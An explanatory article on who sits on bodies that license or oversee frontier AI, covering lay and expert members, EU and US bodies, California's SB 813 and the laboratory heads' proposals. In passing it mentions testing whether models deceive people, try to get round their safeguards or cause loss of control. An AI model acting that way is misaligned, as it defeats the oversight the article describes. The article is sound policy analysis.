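# Lay and expert members on bodies that license or oversee frontier AI

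## What lay and expert members are, and what an AI licensing body decides

A frontier AI licensing body is a public authority whose permission a developer needs before training or releasing one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws mostly define these "frontier" models by the computing power used to train them, their cost, or the developer's revenue. The law that creates such a body has to say who sits on it, including how many members must be experts in the technology and how many must come from outside the field. American lawmakers and the heads of AI laboratories proposed competing designs in 2026. The underlying disagreement is whether outside members improve the body's decisions or only make them easier to accept.

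Licensing is an old tool in aviation, banking and medicine. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) compares it with two weaker tools. Under self-regulation, firms agree on safety standards and outside assessors certify that they follow them. Under supervision, the standards are compulsory, and an authority fines or publicly names firms that break them. Supervision acts after the fact, whereas under licensing a firm needs permission before it can release a model. The nearest parallel is the rule that a company may sell a drug only after proper testing. Anderljung and colleagues thought that a licence to develop a model might also be necessary, because thieves can take a model before its release, and because firms often use a model internally and try it on small groups long before the public sees it. They reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities.

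### Kinds of member

A lay member, often called a "public member" in American law, is a full member of the body who neither practises nor does research in the regulated field. An expert member holds the seat because of technical knowledge of that field. A representative member speaks for a group, such as workers, consumers or small firms. An independent member has no financial tie to the regulated firms.

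"Lay" describes what a member knows, "public" whom she speaks for, and "independent" who pays her. People often use the three words interchangeably, and one person can fit more than one of them.

| Member | Knowledge of AI | Speaks for a group | Financial tie to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired AI researcher who has sold her shares | Expert | No | None |
| Safety manager on leave from an AI laboratory | Expert | No | Yes |
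| Engineer who works for a consumer association | Expert | Consumers | None |
| Trade union official | Usually lay | Workers | None |
| Judge | Lay, though expert in law | No | None |
| Hospital nurse who answered an open call | Lay | No | None |
| Former mayor with shares in an AI firm | Lay | No | Yes |

This board has a lay majority (four of seven) and an independent majority (five of seven). But only the judge and the nurse are lay, have no financial ties and answer to no group, which is roughly what people mean by a "public member". If a law required only an independent majority, retired researchers could fill those seats. Requiring only a lay majority would let the mayor count towards it despite his shares, so it would do little by itself to prevent capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it regulates.

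A definition of "lay" that excludes only current practitioners would let the retired researcher take a lay seat. The British statute on embryo research prevents this for the chair of its licensing authority by excluding anyone who is or has been a doctor.

The union official and the nurse are both lay members, but they are not interchangeable. In *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (1989), Daniel Fiorino, then a policy adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), observed that Americans took part in national decisions about risk almost entirely through organised interest groups, an arrangement that favoured whoever already had money, information and staff. He wanted room for "amateurs", people who take part as citizens and not as part of their job. The union official speaks for others as part of his job, so giving him a seat does not make room for amateurs.

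### The parts of a licensing decision

Suppose a developer asks to release a model that is very good at biology. To answer, the board has to judge what the model can do, how likely harm is, how well the safeguards work, how much risk is acceptable, and who should bear it.

Model evaluations test a model's abilities or tendencies to provide evidence about its risks. For example, they can examine whether a model could help someone without training to design and make a biological weapon. The answer doesn't depend on what anyone on the board wants. The same is true of how well the safeguards work, which testers measure by trying to trick the model into helping with a harmful request and counting how often they succeed. The likelihood of harm is also a factual question, but it is much harder to answer, and a board can only estimate it, because it depends on how many people would attempt an attack,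 what else they would need, and whether the model supplies the piece they lack.

Acceptable risk is a different sort of question, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the testers' best estimate is that releasing a model adds 1 in 20,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that would kill 100,000 people. Release would then cause five expected deaths a year. Suppose the model would also speed up medical research enough to save 50 lives a year. A board that counts expected deaths would grant the licence, but one that thinks a single catastrophe is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many years may refuse it without making any error in arithmetic. The estimate is also uncertain. If the true risk could be ten times higher, expected deaths could rise to 50 a year, equal to the number of lives saved. Someone has to decide whether the developer or the public gets the benefit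 of that doubt, and further testing of the model can't settle this.

Who should bear the risk is also a value question. The victims of an attack may be neither customers nor shareholders of the developer. The board can do more than approve or refuse a release. Anderljung and colleagues describe a range of outcomes from unrestricted release to no release, with release under safeguards appropriate in many cases. For instance, allowing only vetted laboratories to use the model's biological abilities lowers the risk to bystanders but burdens the developer and honest users.

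This suggests a simple division of labour, in which experts settle the first three parts and lay members contribute to the last two. American regulators have used a version of it since the 1980s. As Fiorino recounts, a 1983 report from the National Academy of Sciences separated "risk assessment", the scientific estimate of a danger, from "risk management", the choice of how to respond, and the EPA built its approach on that separation. Both the Academy and the EPA admitted that the scientists' assumptions could greatly affect the estimate.

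Analysts make value judgements before they measure a risk. The National Academies' *Judgment in the Risk Decision Process*, a chapter of a 1996 report on how to inform decisions about risk, gives several examples, including a 1987 accident in Brazil in which two men looking for scrap metal broke open a capsule of radioactive caesium. Four people died and 50 needed treatment for contamination, so by casualties the accident was local. But the clean-up cost $20 million, and the wholesale value of the state's farm produce then fell by half. Whether the accident was small or large depends on which losses the analyst decides to count.

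A second case from the same chapter is closer to licensing. Chester, Pennsylvania, was a poor and largely African American city of about 40,000 people, with two oil refineries, a trash incinerator and several toxic waste sites, when a company proposed a soil decontamination plant there. The state's environmental regulator planned to estimate only the extra health risk from the new plant. Community representatives objected that the city already had more than its share of pollution, and the regional office of the EPA agreed to study the city's pollution as a whole. An AI board would also have to choose between assessing the danger that one more model adds to those already on the market, which may be slight each time, and assessing the danger from all of them together.

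*Inserting the Public into Science* (2005) describes the standard view in the philosophy of science, on which values may guide the choice of research problems and the uses of results, but nothing in between. The Chester case fits even this strict division of labour, because residents changed the question and scientists still did the measuring. So someone can believe that experts should do the measuring and still want outsiders present when the board decides which tests to demand. The case is weaker support for giving lay people seats on the board, because the Chester residents were affected people who argued from outside and were heard without having a vote.

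Harvey Brooks, a writer on science policy whose work Fiorino reviews, proposed "mixing together experts and generalists and forcing a continuing dialogue among them". He rejected the alternative of a "science court" that would rule on the facts and pass them on to politicians. He thought the lay participants would need time to immerse themselves in the subject, access to specialists, and protection from lobbyists and the press. Even then, he would have used them only on selected issues that the experts had failed to settle.

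### Fiorino's three reasons

In 1990 Fiorino sorted the arguments for public participation in risk decisions into three types, which later writers have relied on heavily. Kiss (2014) restates them in *Why Should the Public Participate in Environmental Decision-Making?* The substantive argument is that lay judgements about risk are as sound as those of experts, and sometimes sounder, because people outside a discipline notice problems and solutions that its members miss. The instrumental argument is that lay participation makes decisions more legitimate and leads to better results. The normative argument is that rule by technicians is incompatible with democratic ideals, so people have a right to a say even if it doesn't improve anything.

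Listing "better results" as an instrumental reason is confusing, since it sounds like the substantive reason. Wesselink, Paavola and colleagues distinguish the two more clearly in *Rationales for public participation in environmental policy and governance*. An organiser with instrumental motives wants to restore credibility, calm conflict and prevent later challenges, and does not open the policy's goal to discussion. An organiser with substantive motives must be ready to change the goal if a participant finds something new.

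A body has legitimacy when people accept its right to decide, even if they dislike the decision. It has credibility with a particular audience when that audience believes its decisions are competent and honest. A board of respected engineers might be credible to other engineers but have little legitimacy with anyone else.

The three reasons also support including different people. According to Wesselink and colleagues' summary, the normative reason supports including people who have a stake, the substantive reason people who bring additional knowledge, and the instrumental reason people who could block the decision or whose help it needs. On the invented board, the instrumental reason supports including the union official, whose members could strike. The substantive reason supports including the nurse only if she knows something the researchers don't, perhaps how a hospital would cope with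 an outbreak. A legislature that wants all three benefits from the same two lay seats may not find anyone who can provide them all.

In practice, officials seem to care mostly about acceptance. Wesselink and colleagues interviewed 43 professionals in water and nature conservation across eleven European countries and found that instrumental motives dominated, together with a fourth, "legalistic" motive, which was to hold a participation exercise because the rules required one. They also cite an earlier survey of English highway authorities, with a 71% response rate, that found mainly instrumental motives and hardly any normative ones. Both studies concern officials' motives for inviting the public, in fields some distance from AI, and an official who wants only acceptance may still get a useful warning from the person he invited.

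Critics who say that lay members add "only legitimacy" to an AI board are claiming that the substantive reason for including them fails. They need not deny the instrumental reason, and usually rely on it. Evidence that lay members found a risk the experts had missed, or obtained a better licence condition, would count against the critics' claim, but evidence that the public trusts a mixed board more would not. The normative reason doesn't depend on either kind of evidence, because people with a right to a say keep it even if they add nothing new.

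The claim is harder to make precise when a decision depends on values. The experts on a board might accept a level of risk that nearly everyone outside the field would reject, and the lay members might persuade them to set a stricter condition. Acceptable risk has no technically correct level, so a condition that better fits the values of the people exposed looks like an improvement in the decision itself, though a critic could say the decision has only become more popular. *Deliberation*, another chapter of the National Academies' 1996 report, similarly treats wider discussion as a way to make the analysis fit what the affected parties need to know. It also concedes that there was little systematic knowledge of what works, and that wider discussion takes time and money and can serve people who benefit from delay.

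### Deciding, advising and auditing

A member's influence depends on the body's powers. A deciding body grants, refuses or revokes licences, and its decisions bind the developer. An advisory body makes recommendations to a minister or agency head, who may ignore them. An auditing body checks whether a developer has followed existing rules, and reports what it finds. Some bodies combine these roles. For example, a self-regulatory organisation is funded by an industry and sets and enforces rules for that industry under government supervision.

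Fiorino cared a great deal about the difference between deciding and advising. He criticised American practice, in which "comments are noted, views are heard", but power does not shift. He wanted citizens to settle policy jointly with officials, on roughly equal terms. By that standard, a lay seat on an advisory committee is valuable only to the extent that the decision-maker tends to follow the committee's advice.

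The number of lay and expert members matters most on a body that makes decisions. On a body of seven, lay members can refuse a licence against the united advice of the experts if there are four of them, but not if there are two. On an advisory committee, where the majority view isn't binding, one well-argued dissent may have as much influence as a vote. Auditing depends most on technical skill, because whoever wrote the rules has already made most of the value choices.

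Even so, letting people take part in safety checks can affect what they accept. Fiorino reports a survey in five Massachusetts towns on whether residents would take a hazardous waste facility. Offers of compensation made almost no difference, and the proposal to let local officials and citizens carry out regular safety inspections changed attitudes most. This supports the instrumental reason, at least for waste sites, though a survey of attitudes cannot show whether such inspectors would detect leaks.

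Lay members' influence depends as much on when they join the process as on their formal power. The National Academies complain that agencies too often bring in outsiders only once the risk report is complete. A lay member of a licensing board who first sees an application at that stage can vote on it, but the staff have already chosen which harms to measure. A list of members' backgrounds also doesn't show who holds the power, because a statute can seat lay people on the deciding board with a technical panel to advise them, or experts on the board with a citizen panel to advise them.

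## Who sits on the AI oversight bodies that exist or have been proposed

None of the main AI oversight bodies that governments have created or proposed reserves a seat for a lay member who represents no group. Several have seats for representatives of particular groups, but some of those seats belong to AI companies.

| Body | What it does | Seats | Who appoints | Lay or representative seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
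| European AI Board | Advises the European Commission and coordinates national regulators | 27 | Each member state | No lay seats; every member represents a government |
| EU Scientific Panel | Advises regulators and warns them about dangerous models | Up to 60 | European Commission | None |
| EU Advisory Forum | Advises the Board and the Commission | No number in the AI Act | European Commission, apart from five permanent members | No lay seats; industry, small firms, civil society and academia share the places |
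| UN scientific panel on AI | Publishes assessments of the research | 40 | General Assembly | None |
| US Super Intelligence Force | Owes a report within 120 days | 4 | The President named its head | None; all four are officials |
| Center in the Great American AI Act (draft, 2026) | Would license auditors of AI developers | An agency, with no board described | Not described | None described |
| Board of Frontier Models, California SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | Would have approved state rules on frontier models | 9 | Governor 5, leaders of the legislature 4 | No lay seats; 2 representative |
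| AI Standards and Safety Commission, California SB 813 (draft, July 2026) | Would have set voluntary standards for AI audits | 7 | Governor 4, Assembly Speaker 1, Senate Rules Committee 1; Attorney General sits by office | No lay seats; 5 representative |
| Working groups under SB 813 (enacted, September 2026) | Advise a state agency | No number | The agency | None guaranteed |

### Advisers in the EU, at the UN and in Washington

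None of these bodies licenses frontier models. Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission supervises the most capable general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but developers don't need its permission before release, so this is supervision rather than licensing in Anderljung and colleagues' terms.

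China's rules may be closer to a licence. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, a government agency. The requirement depends on the kind of service, not the model's capability, and the rules create no board on which lay people or experts could sit.

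The three EU bodies in the table give advice, and the Commission makes the decisions. Each member state sends one representative to the AI Board. The Commission picks the members of the Scientific Panel for their up-to-date technical knowledge, and they must be independent of AI developers. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", and the Commission then decides whether to act.

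Outside interests are represented on the Advisory Forum, which the Act requires to balance commercial and non-commercial members, and small and large firms. But the Commission must choose members with recognised expertise in AI. A consumer association could nominate an engineer, but a nurse without AI expertise who answered an open call would not qualify. The EU has separate bodies for governments, scientists and interest groups, and none of them makes the decisions.

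The UN's panel resembles the EU's scientific one. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Its reports are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. The American Super Intelligence Force, formed in October 2026, consists of four officials and has no outside members.

American legislators have put more of their effort into licensing auditors. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to *SB 813* (2026), a hearing analysis by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft would have a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license "independent verification organizations", private bodies that check whether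 developers follow the law. Large frontier developers would have to retain one twice a year. The Center would write the rules on auditors' qualifications and conflicts of interest, and could suspend or revoke their licences.

The federal draft would license auditors rather than models, which is less than the authority to block releases that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for that month. Licensing auditors also makes the choice of who sits where harder to see, because a legislature has to decide who runs the licensing agency and then whether to regulate who sits on the private auditors' boards. The staff's summary of the draft mentions conflict-of-interest rules for auditors but no requirement that either kind of body include outsiders.

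### The Board of Frontier Models

California came close to creating a nine-member Board of Frontier Models in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of very powerful models to safeguard against critical harms. The board would have approved the state's regulations on which models the law covered and how auditors should check their developers.

The Governor would have filled five of the nine seats. One was for the AI industry and one for the open-source community, the programmers who publish software for anyone to use and change. The other three were for experts in AI safety, in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Leaders of the two houses of the legislature would have filled the remaining four. The bill reserved no seats for workers, consumers or the general public.

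The weapons expert is hard to classify under the definitions in the previous section. She might know nothing about machine learning, which would make her a lay member of an AI board. But the board needs someone who knows what building a biological weapon involves to judge whether a model could help someone do it. A statute that divides seats into "AI experts" and "others" would put her in the same category as the nurse.

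Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that rules aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a page about a later Californian bill, reproduces part of his veto message.

### SB 813 starts with private certifiers

The history of SB 813 is the best record so far of legislators working out who should sit on an AI body, because its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, rewrote the membership several times and the committees published their reasons for some of the changes. The bill began in February 2025 as a measure on occupational therapists' client records, and in March McNerney replaced the entire text with a plan for AI safety.

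Under California's SB 813, the Attorney General would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three-year terms to certify AI models and applications. There would be no public board. Certification would bring civil immunity for harm that the model caused, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Each certifier would audit its own board composition, funding and inclusion of civil society in its work every year, and report the results to the Attorney General. The bill set no minimum for any of these.

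Both sides of the argument criticized the bill in letters reproduced by CalMatters. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the certifiers would exclude industry, and wanted a state authority with more technical expertise than the Attorney General's office. TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, warned against "overly academic approaches to AI safety". A coalition of groups advocating for democracy, children and fair technology objected to giving public authority to private bodies at all, and consumer lawyers opposed the immunity for certified developers. The Judiciary Committee reduced the immunity to a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. The bill then stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee in May 2025.

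### A commission with eight seats, then seven

When McNerney revived the bill in January 2026, he dropped the presumption and replaced the Attorney General with a public body, the California AI Standards and Safety Commission. *SB 813* (2026), by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, describes how the commission would choose the private auditors, now called independent verification organizations, after judging whether their plans kept risk to an acceptable level. The commission would also compare standards, advise state agencies and report to the legislature every two years. The Senate passed this version 31 to 7.

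The membership changed again in June and July, as the drafts on CalMatters' page show.

| Seat | January 2026 | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI businesses | Two people with a "comprehensive understanding" of AI, who could not work for a developer or deployer | Two representatives of businesses, one with more than 100 workers and one with fewer | Same as June |
| Research | Someone representing educational and research institutions | An academic who has researched AI safety | Same as June |
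| Civil society | Governor's choice | Governor's choice | Assembly Speaker's choice |
| Workers | Governor's choice | Governor's choice | Senate Rules Committee's choice |
| Accountancy | None | President of the California Board of Accountancy | An accountant with experience of AI audits |
| Ethics | An expert in technological or anthropological ethics | None | None |
| State officials | Attorney General, Director of Emergency Services | Attorney General | Attorney General |
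| Total | 8 | 7 | 7 |

The January draft required every member to have qualifications, experience and skills "in the areas of artificial intelligence technology or policy". This included the members chosen to represent workers and civil society, so a union official could sit only if she already knew the field. The EU chose the same combination for its Advisory Forum, whose members represent particular interests but must also have expertise.

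Members could not own shares in AI companies except through funds, and for a year after leaving they could not work for an organisation that the commission had designated. They had a right to see everything applicants sent to the commission. This would have helped non-specialists examine an application before the staff had finished with it, a stage at which the National Academies found that outsiders are usually missing. The pay was $100 per day worked, which suits people who are retired or whose employers cover their time better than it suits others, such as nurses.

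Parts of the draft were clumsily worded. One seat was for a person who understood AI models "that employ fewer than 100 employees", which presumably meant small AI firms. The ban on working for a "deployer" of AI applied to employees of any organisation that puts an AI system into operation in California. Read literally, it could have excluded employees of most universities, unions and charities, where the commission would have looked for several of its members.

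On 16 June McNerney removed the skills test, the ban on industry jobs and the ban on shares. Companies that had been shut out in January now had two of the seven seats. The amendments also changed the commission's job to writing voluntary standards for auditors to apply, with one tier for compliance with state law and another for systems that went well beyond it. The commission would also write the criteria for recognising an auditor as an independent verification organization, but the Business and Consumer Services Agency, the state department that housed the commission, would decide which auditors to recognise.

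McNerney's press release, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, described a commission "made up of AI industry experts, academics, and public officials". The bill provided for only one academic, and it included seats for workers and civil society that the release did not mention. The industry seats did not require AI expertise. Each was for a representative of a business that "develops or deploys" AI, so a supermarket chain with a customer-service chatbot could have been represented by its lawyer.

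Only the academic had to know anything technical about AI. How much the other six members knew would depend on whom the appointing officials chose, so a legislator who voted for the June text could not have known whether it created an expert commission or a mostly lay one, even though it specified every seat by name. The July text slightly raised the guaranteed minimum of expertise by replacing the president of the accountancy board with an accountant experienced in auditing AI and other technology systems.

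The drafts of that summer also gave two reasons for mixing the members, but no evidence for either. Their opening findings said that safety standards benefit from people with "technical, economic, legal, workforce, and public interest perspectives", a substantive reason in Fiorino's sense. They also said that consensus-based standards promote public trust, an instrumental reason.

The seven seats in SB 813 would stay empty if another bill, AB 1709, passed and created an "e-Safety Advisory Commission", which would take over the AI work. The committee's staff said this was meant to avoid duplicate commissions. The people writing California's AI audit standards might therefore have held seats drawn up for a different bill.

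### Who appoints, and whether seven people are enough

Under the June text, the Governor appointed five of the seven members. The president of the accountancy board and the Attorney General held the other two seats because of their offices. Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, made its support conditional on the legislature appointing "a meaningful share" of the members, so that no branch of government would have undue influence over a body whose standards affected the public, industry and government.

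McNerney agreed to give the Speaker of the Assembly the civil society seat and the Senate Rules Committee the seat for workers. The Governor kept four of the seven seats, those for the two businesses, the academic and the accountant, so he could still appoint a majority by himself. (The Assembly Appropriations Committee's analysis lists five for him, but with the legislature's two and the Attorney General that would make eight members.) Under the compromise, the Governor chose all the members from business and the technical professions, while the legislature chose those who spoke for workers and the public.

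The Chamber of Commerce objected to the idea of a small board, saying, "No seven individuals can reasonably be expected to possess the collective expertise necessary". It argued that AI is used in hospitals, banks, power grids, schools and laboratories, and that standards for each require people who know that sector. Established standards organisations bring together thousands of specialists in committees over many years.

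This objection is fair when applied to standards for every use of AI, but it has little bearing on the choice between lay and expert members. Seven leading machine-learning researchers would know no more about hospital safety than seven members of the public, and probably less than seven nurses. The objection is also weaker against a body that deals only with frontier models, because it would have fewer dangers to consider, though these still range from biology to computer security.

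The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that McNerney could give the commission more staff, or let working groups develop each standard and recommend it to the full commission. Under either plan, the members would mainly judge work done by others. The Appropriations Committee wrote that the commission and its agency would have to hire AI experts under contract to turn the working groups' advice into standards, at an ongoing cost of "likely" tens of millions of dollars. Most of the technical knowledge would therefore have come from non-members, regardless of who the seven members were.

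The California Department of Technology also warned that the commission's standards might conflict with its own duties under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2025 law that makes large developers publish their safety plans. It worried that two state bodies would consult the same people about the same subject. The Appropriations Committee's staff were concerned that the commission's home agency was in its first year, having opened on 1 July.

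### The commission disappears

On 24 August McNerney amended the bill again and deleted the commission. The state would no longer write standards for AI audits. Instead, its Government Operations Agency would set the requirements for independent verification organizations and decide which auditors met them.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, welcomed the deletion the next day in a letter, *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), but still opposed the bill. Neither the letter nor the Senate's final analysis gives a reason for McNerney's decision. The analysis records only that the Assembly had recast the agency's responsibilities.

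After further amendments on 26 August, the Assembly passed the bill on 30 August by 67 votes to 6. The Senate agreed the same day, by 37 votes to 0 according to the official history or 39 to 0 according to the roll call on LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). Newsom signed the bill on 9 September.

California's SB 813, as enacted, creates no commission, but some published summaries wrongly describe one. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a page on a legislative tracking site, first describes the California AI Standards and Safety Commission and its duties, then prints the enacted text, which does not mention that commission.

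Under the enacted text, the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its requirements and criteria. It must also convene working groups to help identify standards. The law's only membership rule is that these groups must include AI safety experts and "engineers from AI companies that are competitors", though the agency may add other people. The word "competitors" presumably stops one company from supplying all the engineers. The law doesn't specify the size of the groups, how the agency should choose members, or whether members vote.

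Consumer, labour and civil society organisations are the sixth of nine entries in a separate list of groups the agency "shall consult as appropriate". The list also includes AI auditors, universities, AI companies and "any other relevant stakeholders". Since the agency may consult "any of" them, it could plausibly satisfy this clause without speaking to a trade union. It could also invite a union into a working group, because the membership rule sets only a minimum. But between July and September, workers lost their guaranteed vote on the body that wrote the standards and were left with no guaranteed role.

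Businesses also lost their two votes when the commission was dropped, and safety experts lost the one they had through the academic's seat. The law still guarantees safety experts and engineers from AI companies places in the working groups, but these roles are advisory. The agency must report the groups' findings to the legislature but does not have to adopt them.

The law also sets few rules on who runs the auditors. An independent verification organization must have staff with enough technical expertise and must manage its conflicts of interest. It may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result. The 24 August draft defined such an organization as having no financial dependence on that company, but amendments two days later replaced this definition with the rule on fees. The law leaves out the 2025 plan's yearly check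 on board composition and civil society representation.

Under California's law, developers can build or release a model in the state without an audit or an independent verification organization. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called the law a voluntary framework in the press release on the signing, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A companion measure, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. Illinois went further in 2026 and required large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year.

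### Supporters and opponents

Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813, argued throughout for putting specialists in charge. It claimed that independent verification would "place subject matter experts at the center of standard-setting". McNerney likewise described standards created by "independent, third-party experts and academics" in his statement of purpose, which the committees reprinted for every version of the bill. He used those words in January, when the proposed commission was to have people representing workers and civil society, and again in August, when the bill no longer included the commission.

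The seven-seat version attracted the widest support. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, favoured a system in which the state would set the outcomes the public wanted and qualified experts would check whether AI systems achieved them. This is close to the division of labour between values and measurement described in the previous section, though Omidyar assigned the values to the state and not to lay members in particular. Oakland Privacy, Children Now, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Little Hoover Commission, a state watchdog that had already called for a central body on AI policy, also supported the seven-seat version.

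TechNet and a business group from the San Fernando Valley opposed that version, mainly because they feared that rules would conflict from state to state. The Chamber of Commerce would have dropped its opposition in return for amendments. In the letters that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, no supporter or opponent asks for a seat for an ordinary member of the public.

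By 30 August the Senate's analysis listed three supporters, Anthropic, Encode and Fathom, and one opponent, the Business Software Alliance. Anthropic wanted outside evaluators with the technical ability to "check the homework" of AI developers. The Business Software Alliance doubted that the law would ensure auditors had that ability, because the state could approve them without requiring minimum experience, outside accreditation or an independent test of their methods.

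## The case for an expert board that consults the public from outside

People who want experts to hold every vote on a licensing board think the public's values should reach the board from outside, through legislation, consultation and citizens' assemblies, as general rules that the board then applies to each model. They can accept that no test determines how much risk is acceptable, but they don't think the remedy is to seat two or three lay people among the experts. The EU's Advisory Forum is a partial example of outside consultation, since it advises without deciding, though its members must know about AI.

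One good argument for consulting the public from outside the board is that two lay members can't represent a whole country, however conscientious they are. Suppose one person in five firmly believes that no company should release a model whose behaviour its own engineers can't explain. If a legislature picked two lay members at random, there would be a 64% chance that neither held that opinion. With 30 people, the chance that none held it would fall to about 0.1%.

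Rules made in advance are also easier to inspect. If a lay member persuades her colleagues to impose a stricter condition on one model, outsiders may never learn the principle behind the decision, or whether the board will apply it to the next developer. People can criticize a published rule, such as one that counts one death in a catastrophe as much as two deaths in separate accidents, and a legislature can change it.

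### Who would decide under the laboratory heads' plans

In the summer of 2026 the heads of three leading AI companies each described a body to oversee frontier AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June, and Anthropic (2026) released a more detailed framework with it. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed on 1 July with a Financial Times article, which SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes. Two weeks later Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

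| | Hassabis | Amodei | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of body | Standards body, paid for mostly by industry, under federal oversight | Government agency | International forum led by the US |
| Who tests models | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | The agency, or private evaluators that it authorises | Not specified |
| Who could stop a release | Nobody at first, later the body | The government, possibly only through a court | Nobody directly, though the forum could deny access to those who break its rules |
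| Members | Independent experts in the majority, with industry, government and open-source members | No board described | Government representatives, independent technical experts "and others" |
| Route for the public's values | None described | Yearly comments on which developers to cover | Elected governments |

Hassabis's plan comes closest to a pure expert board. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers at their expense, under the supervision of a federal agency. The AI version would set benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold would count as frontier. Its developer would voluntarily share the model up to 30 days before release, for tests of whether it helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, deceives people, or tries to get round its safeguards. Hassabis's essay gives 30 days as a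 maximum, though Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, gives it as a minimum. Once the tests had been shown to work, passing them would become a condition of deployment in the United States, and the body would in effect be a licensing authority.

The essay calls for a board that "includes independent leading technical experts and open-source representatives". The phrase "majority-independent" comes from an Axios interview, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. In it, Hassabis imagines winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, serving alongside members from industry, government and the open-source community. The independent seats are for researchers like these, and the plan offers none to lay members such as judges or nurses. The essay does not specify how many members the board would have, who would appoint them, or which past ties to a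 laboratory would disqualify someone (a later section discusses such ties).

Hassabis writes that some questions "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone". His examples are how an economy would work after scarcity, what would give life meaning, and how the human condition might change, and he puts them after the technical problems. But the pass mark on a biological-weapons test has to be set before the first model takes it. Setting it is partly a question of acceptable risk, which the experts in his plan would answer by default.

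Amodei's plan relies less on a board and more on the state. He compares frontier models to airliners and wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block or reverse a release. Qualified outsiders would test each large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* describes an agency able to block a release "immediately, from Day 1". Anthropic's framework is more tentative, listing several ways to give the agency that power and saying policymakers could begin with a lighter one.

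To prevent overreach, one of the framework's options would let the agency act only on listed violations, rather than on its own view of how dangerous a model is. The violations include a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, and a finding of "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" in the developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation. So the person who decides whether a risk is significant would probably work for a testing company. Another option would make the agency sue for its remedies, which would give a judge, a lay person in this field, the last word on the release of a frontier model.

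Altman's forum would set standards, analyse the capabilities and risks of models, and give access to the technology to countries and companies that follow the rules. He comes closest to a theory of who should decide in a passage that Reece (2026) reproduces: the laboratories build the technology, "but citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules". This is the view that the public should have its say from outside the body, in this case through the legislature. It fits awkwardly with an international forum, where citizens would be several steps away from the people writing the standards. According to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026), when Altman raised the idea at a G7 summit in June, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, compared it with the Financial Stability Board. Finance ministries, central banks and regulators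 run that board. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged governments to accept the companies' offer only if civil society joined the process and the results were enforceable.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, as the main federal institution for frontier safety, but it would not create a domestic licensing body. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator could not block a deployment under this plan.

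### What expertise is worth in a vote

In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet worked out when a majority is more likely to be right than its individual members. His jury theorem applies to a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Suppose each member has the same probability *p* of being right, *p* is above one half, and members make mistakes independently. The majority is then right more often than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, the effect reverses and a larger group does worse.

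Take a board of seven that has to say whether a model would give real help to someone building a biological weapon. The majority is correct if at least four members are, which has the probability

$$P = \sum_{k=4}^{7} \binom{7}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{7-k}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly *k* members are right. The binomial coefficient counts the ways of choosing which *k* they are.

| Members who are right | Each right 80% of the time | Each right 55% of the time |
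|---|---|---|
| Exactly 4 | 11.5% | 29.2% |
| Exactly 5 | 27.5% | 21.4% |
| Exactly 6 | 36.7% | 8.7% |
| All 7 | 21.0% | 1.5% |
| Correct majority | 96.7% | 60.8% |

Seven judges who are each right 80% of the time, deciding by majority vote, make about one mistake in 30 decisions. Seven who are each right 55% of the time make about two in five. A board with four of the better judges and three of the weaker ones reaches the correct answer in 87.4% of cases, while three of the better judges voting alone would reach it in 89.6%. On a technical question, then, the three weaker votes lower the board's accuracy by more than the fourth expert's vote raises it.

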